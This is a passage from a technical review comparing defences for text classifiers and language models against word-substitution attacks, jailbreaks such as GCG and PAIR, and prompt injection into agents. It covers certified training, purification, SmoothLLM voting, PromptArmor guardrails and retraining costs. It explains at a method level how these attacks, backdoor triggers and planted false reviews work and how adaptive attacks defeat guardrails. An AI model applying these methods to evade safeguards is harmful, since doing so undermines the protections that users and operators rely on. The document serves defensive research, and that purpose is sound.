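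| Training | Averaging, attacked | Averaging, proved | Convolutional, attacked | Convolutional, proved | LSTM, attacked | LSTM, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Data augmentation | 34.6 | 3.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Certified | 70.5 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 74.2 | 64.7 | 63.0 |

The convolutional network's accuracy under attack rose from about 8% with ordinary training to 35% with augmentation and 75% with certified training. Its accuracy against the worst possible substitutions lies between the proved minimum and the accuracy under attack, which may be too high because the attack can miss substitutions that cause errors. That range is 74.2% to 75.0% with certified training and 0.3% to 35.2% with augmentation.

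Certified training also changed the kind of error that remained, almost eliminating errors that required many word swaps. The ordinarily trained network sometimes failed after a single swap. For example, its classification of a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" went from negative to positive when "discovered" replaced "found". However, certified training reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

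The comparison with augmentation is less decisive than it looks, because the augmented networks trained on four randomly altered copies of each review, not on the results of an attack. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) included a stronger method that trained on substitutions chosen to cause errors. Under the genetic attack with its language-model filter, this method reached 80.0% accuracy with the averaging network and 76.0% with the convolutional one, beating certified training on both. It did worse than certified training only with the LSTM, at 56.6%. On simple networks, the main advantage of certified training was therefore the proof, not higher accuracy under attack.

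### Why the ranges become too wide in deep networks

The empty corners of the box are one source of error. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* that this wasted space can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. The GloVe embeddings that Jia and colleagues used have 300 coordinates.

More error builds up from layer to layer, because IBP records a range for each number but not how the numbers depend on one another. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, show the effect with a simple rule that replaces a pair of numbers (x, y) with (0.6x + 0.6y, 0.6y − 0.6x). This rotates the pair by 45 degrees and shortens it by about 15%. Suppose x and y both start between −1 and 1. After two steps, the true values lie within ±0.72, but IBP gives ±1.44. After ten steps, the true values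 lie within ±0.19, while IBP's range has grown to ±6.2. Xie and Alanwar use the rule for a network that reads one word after another, but the same arithmetic applies to a stack of layers.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) write in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* that the excess can grow exponentially with a network's depth. When they applied IBP to BERT, the ranges were too wide to be useful. Jia and colleagues showed that training can keep the ranges narrow in a small network, but it has not done so in a large pretrained one.

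Recent work has extended IBP to longer inputs but not to larger language models. On IMDB, with up to eight counter-fitted substitutes per word, Xie and Alanwar trained a recurrent network that reached 83.7% clean accuracy. They obtained proofs for 72.2% of reviews, and each proof held even when any number of copies of an unrelated passage came before the review. The network has only two layers and no pretraining, and its counterparts with ordinary training yielded no proofs against word substitutions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes IBP, as practical only for small networks so far. It predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

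### Training inside a tighter shape

Two successors to IBP replace the box with the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the word and its substitutes:

point = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

In the worked example, the hull leaves out the troublesome corner (1, 3), and every point inside it scores between 4 and 6, the same range as the actual words. But a deep network bends the hull into a shape that no one can calculate exactly, so these methods train on points inside it without proving anything about the rest.

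Zhou and colleagues' method, Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), picks the weights at random for each word, then follows the gradient towards weights that cause larger errors, training on every point along the way. After training, DNE classifies a text by making several randomly blended copies of it and combining the predictions.

The hull used in training also includes the substitutes of each substitute. If an attacker has already replaced "film" with "movie", DNE blends "movie" with that word's neighbours, some of which may not be neighbours of "film". This extension was the most important part of the method. In one set of tests, removing it lowered accuracy under the genetic attack by 45 percentage points from 75.4%, while removing the blending during use lowered it by only 9.4 points.

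Dong and colleagues' method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), searches directly for the most harmful weights instead of sampling at random. No attacker can type an even blend of "movie", "picture" and "flick", so ASCC penalises weights that are spread across many words. In one experiment, removing this penalty reduced accuracy under PWWS, the WordNet-based attack, from 75.7% to 61.6%.

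DNE and ASCC both did better than IBP in their developers' tests on IMDB. With an LSTM, DNE's accuracy was 77.2% under the genetic attack without the language-model filter and 88.2% on clean text, compared with 64.3% and 76.8% for IBP. ASCC reached 79.0% with an LSTM and 78.2% with a convolutional network, compared with the 64.7% and 75.0% that Dong and colleagues report for IBP. Li and colleagues still class DNE and ASCC as empirical defences in their benchmark, because neither proves that its search found the worst point in the hull. Both also need a list of substitutes to define the hull.

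### Proof by averaging

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) keeps the proof without tracking anything inside the network. It uses a form of randomised smoothing: it makes many copies of the text, replaces every word in them with a random one from a larger set of related words, and returns the label the classifier gives most often.

The proof depends on how little a listed substitution can change those random copies. Suppose the random set for "film" contains 100 words and the random set for "movie" shares 98 of them. Replacing "film" with "movie" can then affect the outcome only when the random draw lands on one of the two words that differ. For each word, let the overlap be the smallest share of its random set that also appears in the random set of any of its listed substitutes. If the attacker may change every word, the share of copies that receive any given label can shift by at most:

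q = 1 − (the product of the overlaps of all the words in the text)

The answer cannot change if the winning label leads the runner-up by more than 2q. Suppose ten words in a review have an overlap of 0.98 and the rest have an overlap of 1. Then q = 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18, and the winner needs a lead of at least 37 percentage points. With 40 such words, 2q is greater than 1, so no lead is large enough to guarantee the answer.

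SAFER keeps the overlaps high by drawing each word's random set from the whole chain of words connected to it by synonyms. If a chain has fewer than 100 words, all its members share the same random set, so swapping one for another has no effect on the copies. Larger random sets make proofs easier but distort the text more. With a convolutional network, certified accuracy was 65.6% with sets of up to 20 words and 81.2% with up to 100. It fell to 65.1% with up to 1,000, because the network then classified even unattacked reviews poorly.

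No one can test every random copy, so SAFER estimates the shares from a sample. Its certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender sets in advance. The calculation needs only the model's answers, so it works with BERT and other large models. Ye and colleagues still trained their classifiers on randomly altered texts, although with BERT they adjusted only the top layer.

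On IMDB, using Ye and colleagues' own substitution list, SAFER's certified accuracy was 87.35% with BERT. With a convolutional network it was 81.16%, against 79.74% for IBP, Jia and colleagues' method, on the same list. Zhao and colleagues later ran both methods on Jia and colleagues' longer list, without the language-model filter, and certified 69.20% of reviews with SAFER and 68.60% with IBP. Their own method, which puts a shallow IBP network in front of BERT and smooths the numbers passing between them, reached 76.45%. A certified accuracy means little unless the reader knows which list was used, since a defender can raise the figure by allowing the attacker fewer words.

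Researchers have since applied smoothing to larger models. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) note that size and restricted access make many older certification methods hard to apply to large language models. Their method hides random words in copies of a text, fills the gaps with synonyms, discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group, and takes a vote among the predictions for the rest. The certificate covers a limited number of changed words and applies to a text that a language model has first shortened by picking out the most important words.

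### What the guarantee covers

Let S(w) be the list for word w, including w itself, and let f(x) be the label the classifier gives to text x. A certificate from Jia and colleagues' method states that:

f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ of the same length in which each word x′ᵢ is in S(xᵢ)

The guarantee holds however many words the attacker substitutes from the list, whatever search method they use, and even if they have full knowledge of the model. Each certificate covers only one text, so a classifier with 74.2% certified accuracy offers no guarantee on the remaining texts. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real software rounds numbers. Most importantly, it assumes that the attacker keeps to the list, so an unlisted synonym, an added word or a misspelling puts the text outside the guarantee.

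Li and colleagues call this condition unrealistic because no defender can control which synonyms an attacker uses. In their comparison, it applies to every certified defence except RanMASK, which hides words at random.

To justify relying on a known list of substitutions, Jia and colleagues cited Alzantot and colleagues' finding that human judges considered texts altered with such substitutes similar to the originals and thought they kept their labels. This finding only partly supports the list, since Jia and colleagues' own examples include "unthinkable" for "incredible" and "desperately written" for "badly written". Dong and colleagues argued that substitution deserves priority because it leaves little for spelling and grammar checkers to detect, unlike misspellings and inserted or deleted words.

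Guarantees were also difficult to prove even when the list was known, as Ye and colleagues pointed out. Jia and colleagues described robustness to listed substitutions as "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a model that truly understands language, and hoped their method would lead to defences against a wider range of attacks. Ye and colleagues left attacks with unlisted words to later work, and suggested adding a general marker for unknown words to every word's list as a simple first step.

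## The case for leaving the model unchanged

Training a model requires access to its weights, and many people who need a defence don't have it. A company that uses a classifier or language model through an online service can send text and read the answer, but cannot alter the model. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) argued in *SmoothLLM* that a defence for such models has to work through queries alone. They also called retraining a large language model computationally infeasible. That claim is now out of date, since the SecAlign family of defences trains models with up to 70 billion parameters, but the lack of access is still a problem for anyone who doesn't control the model.

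Supporters also value portability. Gupta and colleagues point out that a separate component can protect many models, including ones its builders never saw. If the provider replaces the model, the component can stay, whereas developers would have to repeat adversarial training on the new model. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add in *PromptArmor* that a safeguard built on a general-purpose language model improves whenever someone releases a better model.

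A further claim is that such defences need no knowledge of the attack. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, argue that in practice a defender cannot know which substitute words an attacker will consider, and propose cleaning the input instead. This claim is harder to support than the other two because someone still has to train, tune or prompt the cleaning component, and those choices can build in assumptions about the attack. Attackers can also target the component itself.

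### A rewriter trained to undo word swaps

Gupta and colleagues built their rewriter, ATINTER, from T5, a language model that takes text in and produces text out, and the main version has 220 million parameters. To make training data, they ran TextFooler against a BERT classifier on the whole training set and kept every intermediate version of each attacked text. Let x be the original text and x̂₁, x̂₂, …, x̂ₖ the versions after one swap, two swaps and so on. The rewriter T learns to satisfy two conditions:

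T(x̂ᵢ) = x for every i from 1 to k

T(x) = x

Suppose TextFooler changes "film" to "flick" in a review and then "many" to "disparate". The training set gains three inputs: the review with "flick", the review with both swaps and the untouched review. The desired output for each is the original review. Gupta and colleagues include partly altered texts because every swap lowers the probability of the correct label. Training on the untouched review teaches the rewriter to leave ordinary text alone.

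The ATINTER tests used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences averaging nine words. The attack columns show "adversarial accuracy", which is 100% minus the attack success rate.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 4.8 | 31.3 | 13.4 | 18.6 | 33.9 |
| ATINTER | 92.0 | 24.0 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 25.3 | 34.2 |

Under TextFooler, ATINTER raises accuracy from about 4% to 22% of all texts and lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points. The attack still succeeds on 76% of the texts it attempts. Gupta and colleagues set no limit on the attacker's queries, which makes their test harder than most. ATINTER beat the five other defences they tested under TextFooler, the closest of which scored 19.5. Their comparison did not include FreeLB++, the strongest method in the 2021 benchmark.

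The defence works much better with a larger rewriter. Averaged over the five attacks, the score was 20.4 with no defence, 21.9 with a 60-million-parameter rewriter, 29.4 with the main version and 45.9 with a three-billion-parameter version. The smallest rewriter barely improves the score, and the largest is far bigger than the classifier it protects.

### How well the rewriter transfers

Gupta and colleagues then placed the rewriter trained on SST-2, unchanged, in front of other classifiers. MR is another set of film reviews, and MNLI is a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The last column gives results for a rewriter trained on the dataset being tested. All figures are adversarial accuracy under TextFooler.

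| Classifier and dataset | No defence | Rewriter from SST-2 | Rewriter from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 4.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 5.0 | 25.1 | not tested |
| BERT, MR | 10.7 | 29.3 | 21.1 |
| BERT, AG News | 18.2 | 30.8 | 73.0 |
| BERT, MNLI | 1.1 | 2.8 | 16.1 |

The claim that the defence also works for other models is well supported. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, gained as much from it as the classifier that TextFooler attacked to produce the training data. Gupta and colleagues suggest that attacks on a given dataset tend to make similar changes whichever classifier they target.

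Rewriters transfer less well between tasks than between models. One trained on film reviews gains more than 12 points on AG News, which the paper presents as a success. It is surprising that such training helps with news at all, but the gain is less than a quarter of the nearly 55 points from a rewriter trained on AG News. On MNLI, the film-review rewriter does almost nothing. It transfers well only to MR, where it had the advantage of about 67,000 training texts, against 10,000 for the rewriter trained on MR. A defender can keep the rewriter when changing the model, but will probably need to train a new one when changing the task.

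### What the rewriter knows about attacks

A side experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests how much ATINTER gains from training on TextFooler's output. They took 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia, replaced 15% of the words with random neighbours from the GloVe embedding and trained a rewriter to restore the originals. Without training on any real attacks, this rewriter raised the score under TextFooler on SST-2 from 4.8 to 9.6. Training on TextFooler's examples gave 24.0, and training on both gave 26.5. Most of the protection therefore came from the attack examples. Even the Wikipedia training was based on the assumption that an attacker would swap words for their neighbours in an embedding.

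The results for the other attacks are mixed. Under BAE, which uses BERT to find words that fit the sentence, the score on SST-2 moved from 33.9 to 34.2, a difference too small to be meaningful. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to BAE's different source of words. One of their examples suggests why the source matters. BAE changed "The government made a quick decision" to "The doctor made a quick decision", which is good English, so nothing in the new sentence indicates that a word was replaced, let alone that the original word was "government".

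Yet ATINTER helped against DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, even though its training contained no misspellings. The score rose from 18.6 to 25.3 on SST-2 and from 38.9 to 49.7 on AG News, which had its own rewriter. ATINTER's T5 model had already been trained on a lot of ordinary text and may have learned normal spelling from it. If so, the defence's success depends on whether an attack leaves something visibly odd in the text, as well as on whether it resembles the attack used in training.

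Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that someone could attack the rewriter itself. They expect this to be difficult because an attacker sees the classifier's scores but not the rewriter's, and because small changes to a text generator's input tend to cause large changes in its output. They did not test this. TextFooler does appear to have run against the rewriter and classifier together, since it used 137 queries per text instead of 95, but it has no step designed to exploit a rewriter.

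### Masking words and filling them in again

Purification avoids attack examples altogether. The idea comes from image recognition, where a defender adds random noise to a picture and has a generative model remove it, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise. Li, Song and Qiu adapted this to text in four steps:

1. Make several copies of the incoming text.
2. In each copy, hide some words at random and insert extra blanks between others.
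3. Have BERT fill in all the blanks.
4. Run the classifier on every copy and average the probabilities it gives to each label.

Their best-known results come from a version that also retrains the classifier. It uses one BERT model both to fill blanks and to classify, with adversarial training similar to FreeLB. They say it is not a "plug-and-play system". A smaller experiment on 100 IMDB film reviews measures the effect of each part separately. It allowed the attacker 12 substitutes per word, and the figures are percentages of reviews classified correctly.

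| Version | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94 | 10 | 5 |
| Purification with a single copy, classifier unchanged | 87 | 20 | 13 |
| Purification with several copies, classifier unchanged | 94 | 72 | 60 |
| Several copies, classifier trained jointly | 95 | 76 | 67 |
| Several copies, joint and adversarial training | 93 | 86 | 77 |

Purification alone accounts for most of the improvement, which supports leaving the classifier unchanged. But these figures are rough. On the larger test set of 1,000 reviews, undefended BERT scored 20.4% under the same attack, not 10%. The results also depend heavily on limiting the attacker to 12 substitutes. When the attacker could choose from 50, the fully trained version's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 51.0% on the 1,000 reviews and from 61.5% to 34.9% on AG News. Li and colleagues argue that allowing so many substitutes damages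 the meaning of the text, but the 2021 benchmark also allowed 50.

Purification may not work by removing the attacker's words. In a published example, two of the four cleaned copies still contain the attacker's phrase "can not last endless", but the classifier labels them correctly. Averaging over copies matters more than any single repair, as the table shows. However, extra copies stop helping beyond a certain number. Li and colleagues suspect that averaging over more copies gives smoother scores, which help the attacker detect small differences between candidate words. Some of the protection may therefore come from disrupting the attacker's search.

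The blank-filling BERT model needs no attack examples, but the purification procedure is still designed for an attacker who changes individual words. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) makes the same point about general-purpose purification. Its own attack rewrites whole sentences, so it proposes a cleaning step aimed at convoluted and hedged sentences. For image purification, researchers have built attacks that follow gradients back through the cleaning process. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey that covers the BERT method and two later text purifiers, found no comparable published attack on text purification and described the reported gains as "unaudited".

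### Asking a language model for a clean version

A general-purpose language model can rewrite the whole text at once. Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-3.5 in *Adversarial Text Purification*. They reported that a BERT classifier of AG News items reached 81.3% accuracy under the TextFooler attack with 50 substitutes per word, and they cite 19.4% for the undefended classifier.

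Moraffah and colleagues' main prompt, however, includes the correct label. In it, the language model plays a teacher marking a quiz. It is given the altered text, the classifier's wrong label and the correct one, and must write a sentence with the same meaning that the classifier will label correctly. But a defender who already has the correct label doesn't need a classifier. A second prompt, without the instruction about correcting the label, scored 78%, which they take as evidence that the method works when the label is unknown. They do not make clear whether this prompt still contained the label.

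A third prompt is just a request for a paraphrase, and it is the only one that a real defender could certainly use. It scored 52.7%, still a large improvement over 19.4%, with a 2023 model that was given no examples of attacks. But Moraffah and colleagues only paraphrased texts that had already fooled the classifier alone, so TextFooler had no chance to try another word when the paraphrase restored the right label. They also report clean accuracy only for the classifier alone, and do not measure how often paraphrasing makes the classifier mislabel an ordinary text.

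The examples suggest that rewriting a text can sometimes change its facts. One news item reported that US consumer prices dropped as an earlier run-up in energy costs reversed. In the rewritten version, prices fell because of "a significant increase in energy costs". The topic is still business, so the classifier's answer is right, but a system that used the facts in the text would get them wrong.

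Rewriting can also help when the classifier itself is compromised. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) tested a rewriting defence on SST-2 and AG News against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data. The rewriting weakened triggers based on a sentence's style or grammar better than three other defences did. An older filter that removes suspicious words worked only against triggers made of particular words.

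### Adding noise inside the classifier

The attacks in these tests depend on reliable feedback, because the attacker ranks words by how much the score falls when each is deleted. AdvFooler, which Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, makes that feedback unreliable by adding a little random noise to the numbers passing between the classifier's layers:

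output of a layer = h(z + ε), with ε drawn afresh from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ν

Here h is the layer's usual calculation, z is its input and ν sets the amount of noise. When the noise is small, the attacker's measurement of a word's importance becomes approximately:

measured importance = true importance + a · ε₁ − b · ε₂

The vectors a and b describe how sensitive the score is to noise, a for the full text and b for the text with the word deleted. If two words have true importances of 0.30 and 0.25, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacker will rank them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Noise causes the same kind of error when the attacker chooses substitutes.

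With BERT on IMDB, AdvFooler raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 11.9% to 49.1% and the average number of queries from 439 to 2,759. On AG News, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 50.1%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points on IMDB and by a reported 0.5 points on AG News, though the AG News drop is 1.5 points when calculated from the baseline in the same table. Noise can also be combined with adversarial training. On AG News, it raised a FreeLB classifier's accuracy under TextFooler from 49.9% to 63.2%.

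AdvFooler comes closer than ATINTER to needing no attack knowledge. Hoang and colleagues set the amount of noise using only ordinary texts, allowing clean accuracy to fall by about one percentage point. But their choice of where to add the noise may have depended on attack results. When they compared positions on IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler ranged from 25.6% to 49.1%, and the main BERT result matches the best of them. Choosing the position from such a comparison means using the attacks to tune the defence.

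The method also assumes that the attacker relies on a single score for each text. Someone who submits the same text 25 times and averages the scores cuts the random error to a fifth, and would then misrank the two words in the example only about 4% of the time. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this attack. AdvFooler leaves the weights unchanged, but it needs access to the model's internal calculations, so if the model is closed, only its provider could install it.

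### Voting over altered copies of a prompt

SmoothLLM needs only the ability to send prompts to the model. Robey and colleagues designed it against jailbreaks produced by GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a forbidden request. They noticed that changing a tenth of the characters in this string could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. The defence makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each, and collects the model's answers. A judge (a separate test or model) decides whether each answer is a successful jailbreak, and SmoothLLM returns a random answer from the majority group.

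The vote makes a fairly reliable defence out of less reliable copies. If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability α, the probability that at least half of them do is:

P = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every whole number t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α = 0.8 and ten copies, P is about 99.4%.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% of the time on Llama 2, two open models from 2023. With more than six copies of the prompt and random character replacements, its success rate fell below 1% on both. The defence also caused some loss of ability on ordinary questions. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

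SmoothLLM trains on no attacks, but its design relies on a weakness of one family of them, including GCG, whose attack strings are easily broken. PAIR, a jailbreak in which a language model rewrites the request in ordinary language, has no such string. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it did far better on GPT-3.5. Robey and colleagues also attacked the defence with a version of GCG optimised against an approximation of SmoothLLM, and found it no stronger than ordinary GCG. This test went further than anything ATINTER's builders attempted, but it still used the same kind of fragile string.

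The guarantee that comes with SmoothLLM has a similar dependence. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack string fails whenever at least k of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured this and found no such cut-off. For GCG on Llama 2, with k characters replaced, they fitted the curve:

attack success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

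The rate falls to 5% at six characters and never goes below 1.3%. The researchers therefore replaced the assumption with one that allows a small share of altered strings to keep working. The new guarantee is more realistic, but the defender has to measure a known attack to set it. It therefore depends on how past attacks behaved, even though it is meant to cover future ones. The researchers also note that PAIR would need a higher k.

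Later work tried to reduce the damage to ordinary prompts. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced character noise with changes that preserve meaning. Such changes usually require another language model, and *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises the concern that this second model needs defending too. The judge can also make mistakes. When Robey and colleagues changed 20% of the characters, the model often replied that the question was a string of unrelated words, and some judges counted that reply as a jailbreak.

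### Finding and removing injected instructions

Prompt injection gives a cleaning step a more definite target, because the attacker has to add an instruction that the user did not write. PromptArmor places a second language model, called the guardrail, between an agent and the material it reads:

1. The agent retrieves some data, such as an email or a list of bank transactions.
2. The guardrail receives the data with a prompt asking whether they contain an injected instruction.
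3. If they do, the guardrail copies out the injected text.
4. Ordinary software searches the data for the same words in the same order and deletes the match. It allows any characters between the words, because the guardrail's copy often differs in spacing or punctuation.
5. The agent continues with what remains.

Removing the injected instruction lets the agent finish the user's task, whereas a filter that rejects the whole email would prevent the agent from finishing. Shi and colleagues tested removal on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent and four fixed styles of injection. They counted an attack as successful if any of the four styles achieved its goal.

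| Guardrail | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | Clean data wrongly flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 64.3 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.8 | 51.4 | 11.2 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 68.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| o4-mini | 0.1 | 76.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the GPT-4.1 row, the same model serves as both agent and guardrail. It fell for more than half of the attacks as an agent but missed only about one injection in 800 as a guardrail. Shi and colleagues found little sign that it had memorised the benchmark. They left out training-based defences such as SecAlign because these performed poorly on ordinary AgentDojo tasks, a problem that Meta-SecAlign has since largely fixed.

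PromptArmor does not learn from attack examples, and newer models needed little help from the prompt. GPT-3.5, however, needed a definition of "prompt injection". Without one, it missed 60.2% of the injections, and 34.5% of the attacks succeeded. Adding a definition written by GPT-4.1 cut those figures to 15.7% and 6.8%, but GPT-3.5 then wrongly flagged far more clean data. Model size also affected accuracy. In the Qwen3 family, a model with 0.6 billion parameters either flagged most clean data or missed most injections, depending on whether it reasoned before answering, while one with 32 billion made almost no errors of either kind. The defence relies on what a general-purpose model has already learned about attacks, rather than on the defender's training set, which supports the argument that it improves as models do.

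The guardrail reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to fool it as well as the agent. Shi and colleagues tried an automated search against the defended agent, with little success. However, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) included PromptArmor in a broader set of tests, *PIArena*, and found that many current defences fail against attacks that adapt. They also point out that a guardrail that looks for instructions at odds with the user's task may find nothing to remove when the attack supplies false information for that task. For example, if a user asks an assistant which product the reviews recommend, an attacker can plant a false review.

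## What retraining costs, and what checking every input costs

Retraining takes a lot of work up front but adds almost none for each input afterwards. A rewriter, a filter or a vote over altered copies of the input can be easy to set up, but it adds work for every input. Which approach takes less work overall depends on how many inputs arrive and how long one round of training stays useful.

### The extra passes in training

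*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard rule to estimate compute in arithmetic operations per weight per token. A forward pass, in which the model reads a text and produces an output, takes about 2 operations. A backward pass takes another 2 if it only calculates how to change the input, and 4 if it also calculates how to change the weights. Ordinary training therefore takes about 6, and each step of the search for a harmful change takes about 4.

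Suppose a developer runs k search steps and then trains on both the original and the altered text:

cost when training all the weights ≈ 4k + 12

cost when training a small adapter ≈ 4k + 8

An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the original model stays fixed. The adapter formula comes from He and colleagues, and the other formula follows from the same rule. Ordinary adapter training costs about 4.

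| Search steps | All weights | Multiple of ordinary training | Adapter | Multiple of ordinary adapter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.7 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.3 | 28 | 7 |
| 30 | 132 | 22 | 128 | 32 |

FreeLB++, which led the 2021 benchmark, trains on the altered version of a text produced at each step. The 30 steps that Li and colleagues used on AG News therefore take about as much computation per text as 30 ordinary training passes. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps, which take one-sixth of that computation.

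Searching for harmful words takes much more compute than searching for harmful numbers, because words can't be adjusted in small steps. Chen and colleagues call adversarial training of language models "extremely expensive" for this reason. In their own method, SecPO, answering the 240 trial injections for each example takes up to 80 times as much compute, by the rule above, as an ordinary training pass over the same text. This figure excludes the compute used by the models that write the injections and score the answers.

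He and colleagues compared R2D2 and latent adversarial training (LAT) on Llama-3.1-8B, which they had turned into a classifier of film reviews. R2D2 searches for harmful tokens and keeps a pool of them. LAT uses eight search steps to alter the model's internal activations. Ordinary training would take about 25 trillion operations per example.

| Training | Trillions of operations per example | Clean accuracy | Success rate of the GCG attack |
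|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 98% | 97% |
| R2D2 | 3,750 | 100% | 58% |
| LAT | 167 | 95% | 2% |
| He and colleagues' method | 140 | 98% | 15% |

R2D2 took more than 20 times as much computation as LAT and protected the model far less, although He et al. say more rounds of training might improve R2D2's protection.

### Hours on real machines

Measured retraining times are more modest than one would expect from the multiples. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) describes a jailbreak defence in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other. It reports that training a model with about seven billion parameters took four rounds of 1.5 hours each on eight H800 processors, or 48 GPU-hours in all, including the time spent generating attacks. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and the trained model needs no extra computation in use.

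He and colleagues timed LAT on a three-billion-parameter model. On an H200 processor, the main computation took 0.65 seconds for each group of four texts of up to 512 tokens. At that rate, one pass through 100,000 texts would take about 4.5 hours. Both models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which would take longer.

### Testing, lost accuracy and repetition

A retrained model also needs testing, which can take a lot of computation. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested models that score texts instead of writing them, such as those that rank search results. Their search-based attacks try 256 altered texts per step for up to 512 steps, or as many as 131,072 versions of a single text. They found that smaller limits could make a model look more robust than it was.

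*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports the computing time for three jailbreak attacks on one model, using 200 harmful requests and one random seed (a starting point for the random choices in a test). Two of the attacks took about 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour each, and the third, the gradient-based GCG, took 3 to 10. The paper averages its results over ten seeds, so all three attacks together take 40 to 120 GPU-hours per model.

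Run-time defences need testing too, and some take more computation to test than a retrained model. In the 2021 benchmark, TextFooler made about 350 queries per news item against SAFER, and each query took 100 runs of the classifier. The total was about 35,000 runs per item, compared with 419 for FreeLB++.

The loss of clean accuracy is harder to estimate because it varies so much. On the short film reviews of SST-2, Gupta and colleagues found that adversarial training cut a BERT classifier's clean accuracy from 92.4% to 88.4% and barely helped against TextFooler. On AG News, the loss was only 0.8 points. In the 2021 benchmark, augmentation had almost no effect on clean accuracy, and FreeLB++ raised it slightly. Chen and colleagues saw no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks, and Tamber and colleagues' models improved at their ordinary tasks. A large loss is therefore a reason to try another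 training method before giving up on training.

Over time, the largest burden of retraining may be having to repeat it. With augmentation, a new attack can mean generating new examples, then training and testing again. A new base model means another round even if the attacks stay the same.

### Cost is a separate problem from access

Some researchers have used adversarial training on large models, although researchers often describe this as infeasible. He and colleagues apply several versions of it to an eight-billion-parameter model, even though they call it "computationally infeasible" at modern scale, and SecAlign's developers have trained far larger models. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) says that defences based on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) are "already shipping to users".

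*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes automated attacks that Google runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The team used what it learned from attacks on Gemini 2.0 to train Gemini 2.5. It reports that, with enough effort, such training need not noticeably harm a model's other abilities. But it also says that no one can list every possible attack, and recommends further defences around the model.

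So the claim of infeasibility is wrong in general, though it's more plausible for a full search through words at every training step of a very large model. Even there, the obstacle is cost, and some developers can afford it. Google can also spread the cost of one round of training over millions of users, which a small company with its own model can't do.

A customer who can only send prompts to someone else's model can't retrain it at any price, though some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. Even people who can fine-tune a model may lack the money or computing power to do it. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) reports work from 2022 in which outside researchers fine-tuned several of OpenAI's GPT-3 models against prompt injection. They left out Davinci, the largest, because of the price of fine-tuning it. They also left out GPT-2, T5 and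 OPT, whose weights anyone could download, because they lacked the computing power.

Customers who cannot fine-tune their model can use a run-time defence, switch providers or wait for their current provider to retrain. The break-even calculation below applies only to people who can choose to train.

### Making training cheaper

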